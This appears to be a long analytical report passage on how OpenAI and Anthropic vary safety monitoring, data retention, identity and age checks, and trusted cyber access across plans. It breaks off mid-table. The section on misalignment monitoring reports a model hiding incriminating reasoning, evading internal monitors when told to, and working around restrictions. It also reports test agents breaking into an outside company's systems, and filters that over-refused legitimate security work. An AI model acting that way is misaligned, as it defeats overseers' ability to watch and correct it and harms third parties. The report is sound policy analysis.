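It is often hard to tell what a person wants from one message. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Seeing the two conversations together could help OpenAI detect an attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that criminals sometimes steal a business customer's login details, and that this theft is hard to notice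 without knowing the customer's normal traffic.

Comparing conversations can also protect the user. OpenAI's *safety context* safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with this safeguard on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message showed the user's intent.

Most such comparisons require the company to keep text for a while. These are the main retention terms.

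| Customer | Ordinary conversations |
|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Kept until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years for training if the user agrees |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | Kept until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Each user's data settings apply; zero retention is not available |
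| ChatGPT Business (formerly Team) | Each user decides; up to 30 days after deletion |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Administrators decide; up to 30 days after deletion |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse |
| OpenAI API with zero retention | Not kept after OpenAI has processed the request |

All these retention periods have exceptions, mainly for legal duties and for enforcing the company's rules, so a court order can require the company to keep data it had promised to delete.

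Claude's individual plans have identical terms, so paying $200 a month does not shorten how long data is stored. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, if a classifier flags a conversation as breaking the rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, for individual and business customers alike. Anthropic could therefore keep a mistaken score for five years after deleting the text that would show the mistake.

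Training on conversations is separate from storing them for safety. Neither company trains on business customers' data without permission, and both let individual users choose whether their conversations are used for training. If a Claude user withdraws permission, Anthropic stops using their data in future training but does not remove it from models it has already trained.

A small, hidden drawback of not allowing training on one's conversations is that OpenAI's forecast of how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break the rules is less reliable for those users. OpenAI made the forecast before release by having the model write new responses to real ChatGPT conversations, and it used only conversations from people who allow training.

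### Why businesses get more privacy

Banks, hospitals and law firms promise their clients confidentiality, and the law often restricts who may read their files. Anthropic's customers mentioned privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports. They also said that they must notify clients and change contracts whenever a new supplier gets access to their data. An individual may tell a chatbot equally sensitive things, but has no client or regulator insisting on better terms.

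For a few months in 2026, Anthropic narrowed this gap. From 9 June, it stored all conversations with its most capable models for at least 30 days, including those of organizations with zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. The rule changed nothing for Free, Pro and Max users, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

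Competition then created pressure to relax the retention rule. In August, Anthropic wrote that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. A week later, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Anthropic has since announced a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and, until it is ready, lets eligible customers use its generally available top models with zero retention.

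The two systems work in similar ways. The customer keeps the text on infrastructure it controls, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across conversations. OpenAI's staff receive the type and severity of a problem but not the text, even when the system has flagged it. Anthropic sends flags to the customer, whose employees investigate, and does not require a review by Anthropic staff. OpenAI planned to start its rollout in September, and Anthropic planned to phase in its system during the autumn.

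Sending a warning to the customer does little good if the customer is responsible for the misuse, as when a company's managers are running a fraud. Both providers therefore limit who can get these terms. OpenAI requires customers to get approval and accept extra requirements before it excludes their content from its abuse logs. Anthropic can withdraw zero retention, including in response to misuse, and its enforcement systems continue to apply. But vetting the customer who signs the contract doesn't show who is using the account today, so it cannot replace monitoring for stolen logins.

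Even under zero-retention contracts, OpenAI also keeps images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them, because US law requires it to report such material.

Anthropic does not charge for its new system, although a cloud company may charge for the storage. Customers need a certain standing to get these terms, so a Claude subscriber on the most expensive individual plan cannot get them by paying more. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on the design and held discussions with a quarter of the 100 largest US companies.

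### From a flag to the police

After an automated system flags a conversation, a person may read it. For organizations whose data it stores under the June rule, Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read flagged conversations, and it records each access in a log the reviewers cannot alter. OpenAI says it combines automated systems with human review. Under zero retention, its staff have no text to review, only the images the company must report.

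Anthropic may then ban the user. Its *Identity verification on Claude* lists grounds for a ban that include repeated rule violations, creating an account from an unsupported location and being under 18. Banned users can appeal through a form.

Anthropic may also ask Free, Pro and Max users for proof of identity. *Updates to our Privacy Policy* introduced this from 8 July 2026 and does not apply it to Team, Enterprise or API customers. When asked, a user has to photograph a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them there, for example to decide an appeal.

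It is unclear how many people this affects. An Anthropic spokesperson said the check applied to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Anthropic's help page describes wider use, including for access to certain capabilities and in routine checks. The spokesperson was probably describing current practice, and the help page would allow Anthropic to check more users.

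A user with a passport and a good phone can complete the identity check in about five minutes. Someone whose only document is a temporary paper ID or a digital licence faces a much larger obstacle, because Anthropic accepts neither. This resembles the older digital divide, but here people lack an accepted document rather than a computer.

Reports to the police are the most serious step and the hardest to compare. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Anthropic's July policy lets it give individual users' conversations to the police without a court order if it believes in good faith that this is justified. The policy does not cover business accounts, which have their own contracts, but Anthropic could still report a business customer. The policy also doesn't show how often the company shares anything, and the permission may be older than the July update.

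### Stricter refusals for some accounts

OpenAI now has a milder response to suspicious users than banning them. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. For these users, the model refuses a wider range of *dual-use* requests, which have both harmless and harmful purposes, such as a question about how a virus spreads between cells. Two people on the same plan can therefore get different answers from the same model. The overview gives no criteria for the flag and does not link it to what the user pays.

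A milder response than a ban makes sense because most flagged users may be harmless. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of a million users are planning serious harm, and that a system flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 dangerous users and about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. Banning everyone flagged would close the accounts of about 1,000 harmless users, whereas stricter refusals would deny them some answers in a few subjects.

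The setting restricts people less than a ban does, but it is harder to notice and contest. A banned user knows what happened and can appeal, while a biology student whom OpenAI has wrongly flagged may conclude that the chatbot is unhelpful about viruses.

### Age

OpenAI and Anthropic treat children in opposite ways. OpenAI tries to identify them and give them a more protected product, while Anthropic excludes them.

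OpenAI uses various signals to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. If the estimate is under 18, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, which reduces graphic content, sexual and romantic roleplay, dangerous challenges and extreme beauty ideals. In 2025 OpenAI said it would also do this when unsure of a user's age. The account stays active, and OpenAI lifts the extra protections if the user proves to be an adult.

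Parents can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's if the teenager agrees. They can then turn off memory or chat history and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, but they normally cannot read the teenager's conversations. If OpenAI's system and trained reviewers detect signs of serious self-harm, the company may alert the parents. It says it will share only what parents or emergency services need to keep the teenager safe.

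Parental controls help only if a parent knows about them, has time to set them up and has a child who agrees to them. Hargittai's findings on skill therefore suggest that they will reach some households much less than others. Age prediction needs no effort from parents, but OpenAI has to profile adults as well to identify the teenagers.

Anthropic requires users of its consumer apps to be at least 18. If it sees signs that a user is younger, it disables the account until they prove their age through Yoti, an age-checking company, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*. A selfie can be enough, without an identity document. Yoti deletes the images after the check and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. In some US states, app stores also send Anthropic users' ages, which Anthropic cannot correct if they are wrong.

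An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager loses access to some content until she proves her age, while the same mistake at Anthropic locks her out of the whole service. Excluding a real 15-year-old protects him from anything Claude might say, but he may go to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. He may also use Claude unknowingly through another company's product. Anthropic tells companies that serve minors to add their own safeguards, such as age verification, so his protection then depends on a company that may have much less experience with such safeguards.

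These age rules don't depend on what an individual pays. A teenager with a Plus subscription still gets the teenage version of ChatGPT, and one who pays for Claude loses access just as a teenager on the free plan does.

### Watching the agent instead of the user

The monitoring described so far is mainly for detecting users who might do harm. Since September 2026, OpenAI has also monitored for harm by the model itself. This *misalignment monitoring* checks whether an agent is doing what its user asked when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes, such as deleting files. OpenAI applies it to all work in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools, and says that this takes significant computing power.

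The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop the task. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, it does not check each action before the agent takes it, so an agent may, for example, delete files before the monitor reacts. The monitor can also miss problems or stop legitimate work, and a flag does not mean the user broke a rule.

When OpenAI pauses or ends a chat as a precaution, a ChatGPT user can usually open an explanation and, in some cases, let the agent continue. Zero-retention customers get no detailed explanation and cannot resume the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*. A business workspace owner can have alerts from the whole organization sent to one place, an option personal accounts lack. A company with zero retention therefore has the most privacy but gets less help than a Plus subscriber in working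 out what its agent did.

Free users don't have Astra, so they get neither its monitor nor its risks. The lack of a monitor still matters, because weaker models don't always behave better. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Sol worked around restrictions more often than Astra did. OpenAI had a reason to start with Astra, however, because it was the first model to reach the company's highest level of hacking ability, so a single wrong action could do far more damage.

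Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI found that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when researchers told it to try. More monitoring of the strongest model therefore doesn't guarantee that OpenAI sees more of what the model does.

### What monitoring costs

A simple example shows why a company might watch its cheap models less. The numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI has not published what its monitors cost. A user sends 1,000 tokens and gets a reply of 500. A monitor that costs as much per token as GPT-6 Luna reads all 1,500 tokens and writes a verdict of 50:

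cost of monitor = (1,500 × $0.10 + 50 × $0.50) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.000175

| Model that answers | Cost of the query | Cost of the monitor | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.00035 | $0.000175 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.007 | $0.000175 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.035 | $0.000175 | 0.5% |

A better monitor would widen the difference. One at Sol's price would cost $0.0035 per query, which is 10% of the cost of the Astra query but ten times the cost of the Luna query. That would be very expensive for a free service with unlimited chat.

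Percentages are a poor guide to whether a check is worth doing, however, because the monitor costs the same whichever model it watches. Suppose a serious case of misuse does $10,000 of damage and the Luna-priced monitor would prevent half such cases. Checking every message would then pay for itself if only about one message in 29 million led to such a case. But victims bear most of the damage while the company pays for the monitor, so a company that considered only its own costs would check too little.

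Reviewing false alarms could cost more than the computing. If the monitor wrongly flags one message in 1,000 and each takes $1 of staff time to review, this adds $0.001 per message, almost three times the cost of the Luna query. A company that wanted to spend less on free users would therefore save more by cutting human review than by cutting automated checks.

A company can also monitor everyone more cheaply by running a small classifier on every message and sending only suspicious ones to the full monitor. If the classifier costs a twentieth as much as the monitor and passes on 2% of messages, the added cost for Luna falls from 50% to 3.5%. Activation classifiers should also be cheap, because they reuse calculations the model has already made.

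The evidence that companies monitor cheap tiers less is suggestive at best. OpenAI built its misalignment monitor for its most expensive model, and it named Sol and Terra but not Luna when it introduced activation classifiers. Both facts fit the cost argument, but they also fit OpenAI's own explanation that it adapts safeguards to each model's capabilities, since its cheapest models are also its least capable. However, OpenAI treated Luna as highly capable in both hacking and biology, which slightly weakens this explanation.

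The best evidence against the cost argument is that the strictest rules depend on the model, not the plan. The misalignment monitor covers Astra in ChatGPT, Codex and the API, and Anthropic's rules for its top models apply wherever it sells them. The exceptions companies have made for privacy benefit large business customers, who bring in the most money. So far, commercial pressure has visibly weakened monitoring at the top of the market, but its effect at the bottom is only a plausible suspicion. To test that suspicion, researchers would need to know, for each model and plan, what share of messages each monitor checks and how often a person reviews its flags.

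### Protection, restriction and surveillance

The autonomy argument in digital divide theory predicts that poorer users face more surveillance. Claude's published terms show no such difference between the free plan and the most expensive individual plan. The prediction fits better when individuals are compared with approved organizations, which can stop the provider from storing or reading their text, but that difference depends more on organizational standing than on income.

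Restriction follows a different pattern, since real-time classifiers apply to everyone, including zero-retention customers. Some filters are tighter around more capable models, so paying users can have more requests blocked. Stricter refusals also depend on what OpenAI suspects about the user. Protection is the most mixed of the three. Astra users get a monitor that may catch an agent's mistakes, teenagers on ChatGPT get protections whether or not they pay, and zero-retention customers get less help when something goes wrong.

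When an organization moves from ordinary terms to zero retention, surveillance by the provider falls but the real-time checks remain. This fits the prediction that safeguards don't all rise or fall together across plans. The move from Luna to Astra fits it less well, because the misalignment monitor increases both protection and surveillance.

For employees, less monitoring by the AI company may only mean that their employer monitors them instead. OpenAI lets the administrators of Enterprise workspaces decide how long to keep conversations, and Anthropic's new system sends its flags to the customer's security staff. If a bank clerk asks a chatbot about symptoms of depression on her work account, her question may be well hidden from the AI company, but her employer, who has far more power over her life, may be able to read it.

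## Access by identity and approval instead of price

A hospital security officer who finds a possible flaw in the hospital's software needs to know whether a criminal could exploit it. The most direct test is to build a harmless version of the attack and see if it works. GPT-6 Astra will rarely build one for her, even on OpenAI's top individual plan, which costs $500 a month. She has to apply for *trusted access*, a programme that gives verified users capabilities the public does not get or refuses fewer of their requests. OpenAI then checks who she is and what work she is allowed to do. For some models in 2026, customers also needed the US government's approval.

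### The case for letting defenders go first

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) traces part of the idea to the researcher Toby Shevlane, who described *structured access* in 2022. Under this approach, a developer offers a model's capabilities through an interface it controls, so that it can set rules, watch for abuse and cut users off. Every ChatGPT plan is structured access in this broad sense. *Differential access* means using that control to treat groups differently, so that people who protect computer systems get a dangerous capability before potential attackers do.

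The argument is strongest in computer security, because attackers can use a flaw in a program only until someone fixes it. Suppose a model can find a hidden flaw in the software that runs hospital drug pumps. If the manufacturer gets the model six months before attackers do, instead of on the same day, it can find the flaw and send hospitals a fix before the attackers start looking. The head start helps little if attackers already have a similar tool, or if hospitals are slow to install the fix.

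OpenAI also has a biology programme that can help vetted organizations with risky laboratory work that filters otherwise block, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. A head start achieves less in biology, because nobody can send the public a fix for a new pathogen within days. The better reason for the programme is that the filters obstruct legitimate scientists.

In August, many defenders were also facing high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models block most security work. Trusted access is therefore partly a remedy for a problem that the companies' own filters create.

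### What approval changes

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two levels of the company's Daybreak programme. *Daybreak Blue* is for everyday defence: finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins and checking that fixes work. *Daybreak Red* is for specialists who do advanced research on flaws or test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission.

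Organizations can apply for their teams, and individuals for themselves. OpenAI verifies applicants' identity, requires legal declarations from them, restricts them to approved uses and monitors what they do. Since 1 September it has also required individual members to use a hardware security key, a small device that stops anyone from logging in with only a stolen password.

When OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August, it removed the system-level filters that screen Blue members' security requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but left the refusals trained into the model. Red members get a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

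In tests reported by OpenAI, Daybreak Blue raised both Sol's and Astra's completion rates to 100% on tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. The next table shows results for two kinds of work closer to an attack, first with the default safeguards and then with Blue. A proof-of-concept exploit is the harmless attack that the security officer wanted, and red-teaming is a simulated attack on a whole system.

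| Tasks completed | Sol, default | Sol, Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

These percentages depend on both the model's skill and how often the safeguards let it do the work. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, but it completes fewer exploits when both run at their default settings. The 100% figure means that Blue's safeguards did not interfere with OpenAI's test tasks. The models could still miss flaws in a real hospital's network.

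Blue still excludes the most dangerous work. OpenAI also tested requests such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. Sol completed 1.5% of these by default and 2.0% with Blue, and Astra completed 3.5% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, with Red, completed 95%. Approval for Red matters far more here than approval for Blue, and no price tier makes nearly as much difference as either.

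Anthropic began with a smaller and more exclusive list. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that partners would use Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Those rates are two and a half times what OpenAI charged developers for Astra in September, but outsiders could not buy access even at those rates. When Anthropic added partners in June, it chose organizations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most of these partners.

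On 6 October, Anthropic merged this arrangement with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser filters on its weaker models. The new version has three levels, as *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, explains:

- *Defense Access* covers monitoring, responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Individual researchers can apply.
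- *Red Team Access* covers simulated attacks and is open only to organizations.
- *Specialized Access* is the level to which Anthropic is moving the Glasswing partners.

All three levels include Mythos 5.1, a successor to the April model. Higher levels have fewer blocks, stricter identity checks and tighter security requirements. All members must let Anthropic retain their data.

Because of the last condition, a large customer such as a bank would have to give up privacy to use Mythos 5.1 through the programme. It can often get zero data retention on Anthropic's public models, but those have the ordinary restrictions. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes specialists as accepting closer surveillance of their work in exchange for models without the usual filters. The autonomy argument in digital divide theory predicts the looser rules but not the closer surveillance.

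### From the companies' lists to the government's

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven other organizations as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The partners got access to Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, as did more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

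On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). CyberScoop reported that President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI within hours. Under the order, according to Just Security, the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", and the government then gets access to it for 30 days. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the developer is then supposed to work with the government and "select trusted partners" on securing critical infrastructure. Taking part is officially voluntary.

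The government went further within two weeks. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic took both offline, days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic summarized the directive as an order to suspend all access. The effect may be the same in practice, because consumer chatbot providers don't normally know their users' nationality. A nationality ban is also wider than a location ban, since it would cover a Canadian nurse working in Ohio.

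On 26 June the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 is the more dangerous model, but restoring it first makes sense if the danger depends on who uses a model as well as on what it can do, since anyone could have signed up for Fable 5. However, Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, said that almost nobody in the security industry saw a factual basis for the action that took Fable 5 offline.

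On the same day, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would at first go only to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI had agreed to this at the government's request but objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. Sol reached the public in July.

By then the government's reviews had expanded to include customers as well as models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of Glasswing and Daybreak partners. The White House said participation was voluntary.

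Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in August the administration had a framework for reviewing new models but no plan to publish it. The framework states that it does not restrict open models after their release. It also relies on companies wanting the government's goodwill, so it has little influence over developers in China.

### Astra's release

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August because of the model's hacking ability, then released it in stages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

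The best evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but that browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so the two sets of tests gave different results for Astra against the best-protected systems.

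OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations on 3 September. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to get access within days, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI released the model's advanced hacking abilities separately, to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue members. A Plus subscriber could therefore use OpenAI's best model for $20 a month, but nobody could get its full abilities by paying alone.

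The federal framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Developers other than the few companies that deal with the White House could hardly know in advance whether they would have to comply.

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted dangerous abilities in different ways. Anthropic kept all of Mythos Preview from the public, including its ordinary programming skills, because it did not trust its filters to separate safe uses from dangerous ones. In June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such abilities. OpenAI sold Astra widely and relied on filters and training to restrict its hacking skills. OpenAI's method leaves a much smaller divide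 between approved users and everyone else, but only while the filters work.

### A proposal for three tiers

Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, want regulators to set access rules that apply to every developer. Their proposal sorts AI systems into three tiers.

| | Learning | Exploration | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Students, teachers, the public | Researchers, developers, businesses | Vetted organizations and purposes |
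| Capability | Deliberately limited | Substantial | At or near the frontier |
| Identity | Anonymous use acceptable | Checks that tighten with capability | Full identification and logging |
| Downloadable weights | Yes | For some systems | No |

Four measures determine the tier: capability (C), autonomy (A), the stakes of the field in which people use the system (D), and its declared purpose and safety record (S). Each measure points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest:

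tier = max(tier for C, tier for A, tier for D, tier for S)

A small model that tutors algebra would be in the first tier on every measure. If its developer let it book and pay for lessons with a parent's credit card for months without asking, it would move towards the top tier, because long operation with delegated authority is the second-highest step on Toh and Jain's five-step scale of autonomy. The tutor could then face the same rules as a model that can hack into a bank. The "highest wins" rule stops a developer from hiding a dangerous ability behind a harmless purpose, but it also overrates systems that are risky in only one respect.

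Within a tier, the regulator limits how widely people can get the system. Toh and Jain write X for the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download it anonymously), and R for the expected harm. K is the strength of the controls that remain, such as logs and the power to cut users off, and it weakens as access widens:

permitted access = the largest X for which R(C, A, D, K) ≤ R_max

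The regulator widens access until the expected harm reaches R_max, the most it will tolerate. Nobody has estimated these quantities, so the formula gives the structure of a rule but not where the limits would fall. It also omits the benefits of access, so a break-in that a hospital suffers because it lacked a tool does not count. And because breadth is a single number, ten hospitals count the same as ten criminal gangs, even though the argument for differential access depends on who gets the model.

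Taken literally, the proposal is much stricter than current practice. Astra is a frontier model and can run for hours with dozens of helper agents, so it would belong in the top tier, out of reach of the Plus subscribers who now have it. It is also unclear whether "frontier" means the best models of the day, which would always keep the public some distance behind, or a fixed level of danger, which would put more and more new models in the restricted tier as they improve.

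The proposal does improve on the American arrangement in one respect, though, by having independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign tiers using published criteria. Toh and Jain accept that this would concentrate power, that models would leak, and that some developers would publish their weights anyway.

### Whether the head start buys safety

The first 50 or so Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, or more than 1,000 a week. Fixing flaws is slower. Claude Security, a scanning product that runs on a public Anthropic model, helped patch more than 2,100 in three weeks, or about 700 a week, according to CyberScoop. The two figures cover different groups of organizations, so they are only loosely comparable, but Anthropic also says that checking, reporting and patching flaws now holds defenders back more than finding them does. Three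 security organizations, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, concluded that defenders were likely to be overwhelmed in the near term.

Six months after Glasswing began, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had not yet reduced the risk enough. Because patching is slow, help with repairs would add more than a better tool for finding flaws, though supporters of early access can reply that slow patching also makes a head start more necessary. Anthropic has moved toward helping with repairs by offering free scans to open-source projects, which write much of the software everyone shares and often have few staff. It is also sending engineers to operators of power grids and water systems.

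Defenders' head start was never certain to last. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, a period that began in early December. OpenAI had a model at its own critical level within three months. Defenders kept their lead over other Astra users only because OpenAI withheld the same abilities from those users, and a company that released such abilities to everyone could end that lead in a day.

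### Who is left out

The most common complaint is that the programmes favour large companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies with access can offer customers something their rivals cannot. OpenAI's partners include Accenture, IBM, KPMG, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that these partners use the models on behalf of their customers, who do not get access. A small hospital can therefore benefit only by hiring a firm that OpenAI has approved.

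The companies can argue that they start with big firms because a fix by Apple or Microsoft can reach hundreds of millions of people outside Glasswing. A small hospital also rarely has anyone who could run such a model, so it may do better with a contractor. The argument about reach is a good one for widely used software, but it doesn't help with an appointment system that a local company wrote for one hospital, because no large partner has a reason to examine it.

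Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. After the June expansion, about 200 organizations had access, which is at most about 0.1% of that number.

Both companies have since opened applications to individuals, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. But some exclusions depend more on status than on skill. A tester who attacks systems with their owners' permission can get Anthropic's Red Team Access if they work for a firm, but not if they are self-employed. OpenAI considers individuals for Daybreak Red, so the restriction is avoidable.

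Foreign defenders can be denied access to a model even when they have the money and skill to use it, because approval also depends on their country's relations with Washington. Until October, Mythos 5.1 was open only to certain verified organizations in the United States, although Glasswing had taken in partners from more than 15 countries in June. OpenAI also restricts access in places it considers high-risk. Foreigners do receive the fixes that American companies publish, but a bank in Nairobi that could afford the model and has a capable security team may still have to wait for someone in another country to examine the software it depends on.

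### Risk and power behind closed doors

Approved users work with weaker filters, so misuse and accidents can do more damage. OpenAI accepts that reduced safeguards add risk from misuse and from the model's own behaviour, and it lists stolen trusted accounts among the threats it plans for. Accidents can also happen without a dishonest user. In 2026, AI agents working through a hacking test for OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards.

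The main reply is that identity checks make users accountable. Daybreak members have proved their identity and made legal declarations about their work, whereas a criminal can open an ordinary account under a false name. OpenAI also encourages members to use a mode that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. If an approved firm attacks someone without permission, investigators have a name and a record to start from. This is an advantage over anonymous access, and a larger one over open-weight models, which leave the developer with no record. But the company holds the record, so a victim or a journalist usually cannot see it.

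The government's role is even less visible. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected in June that political appointees were deciding company by company who got new models, with no law or oversight. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the approvals opaque and "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, considers the voluntary framework in effect a licensing system. Some of these critics oppose the administration politically, but OpenAI, which was cooperating with it, also objected to government approval as a lasting arrangement.

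There are reasons to keep the questions in a hacking test secret. Attackers could use them as a guide, and developers could train their models to get a desired score. Neither reason applies to the rules on who can qualify, how long a decision may take or how a rejected applicant can appeal, so a government could publish those rules without helping anyone break into a computer.

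## Who can misuse which tier, and who is harmed

Most crime that involves AI needs no special access. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that very likely operated from Cambodia. The swindlers used ChatGPT to write adverts and targeted men in Indonesia who clicked on them. Whether those men used AI themselves, and on which plan, made no difference to what happened to them, because a victim's risk depends on the criminal's plan.

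### A simple model of the risk

A rough way to compare tiers is to multiply four quantities:

expected harm = users × share with bad intent × chance that safeguards fail × added harm per success

The harm a model adds depends on its *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with it than without it. If a scammer would have stolen $5,000 with messages he wrote himself and steals $7,000 with a chatbot's help, the added harm is $2,000.

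All the figures in the next table are invented. The table compares a large free tier with a small tier that has a much stronger model, over one year.

| | Free tier | Strong tier |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 900 million | 5 million |
| Would-be fraudsters (1 user in 10,000) | 90,000 | 500 |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 50% | 50% |
| Added harm per successful fraudster | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected harm from fraud | $90 million | $0.75 million |
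| Would-be severe attackers (1 user in 10 million) | 90 | 0.5 |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 20% | 10% |
| Added harm per successful attacker | $100,000 | $1 billion |
| Expected harm from severe attacks | $1.8 million | $50 million |

The free tier causes 120 times as much fraud as the strong tier because it has 180 times as many users. Per user, the strong tier causes more fraud, 15 cents compared with 10. For severe attacks, such as shutting down a region's hospitals, the strong tier causes about 28 times as much expected harm as the free tier, even though it has an average of only 0.5 would-be attackers.

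The $50 million a year is an average based on one billion-dollar attack about every 20 years, so a typical year would have no such attack. A company that looked only at last year's incidents would probably conclude that its strong tier was harmless and its free tier was the problem.

The model's weakest assumption is that people with bad intentions are spread evenly across tiers, since serious attackers have a reason to choose the best tool. If 45 of the 90 attackers on the free tier bought the strong tier instead, the expected harm from severe attacks on the strong tier would rise from $50 million to about $4.6 billion. No other plausible change to the table matters as much, so the most useful number to know is the share of users on each tier who have bad intentions.

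The chance that safeguards fail also depends on how many attempts a person gets. Suppose a safeguard stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. If the company closes the account after three attempts, the chance falls to 14%, unless the person can open another account.

### Hacking ability on each plan

The fourth quantity, added harm, is hard to measure directly, but tests of hacking ability give some idea of it. ExploitBench gives a model the description of a known flaw, the program's source code and the official fix, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. SEC-Bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in large JavaScript engines, the parts of web browsers that run websites' code. The first two rows below give the October scores that 鲍 reported for Luna and Sol. The other scores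 come from OpenAI's September documents, including the launch page for Astra.

| Test | Luna (free) | Sol (paid) | Astra (paid) |
|---|---|---|---|
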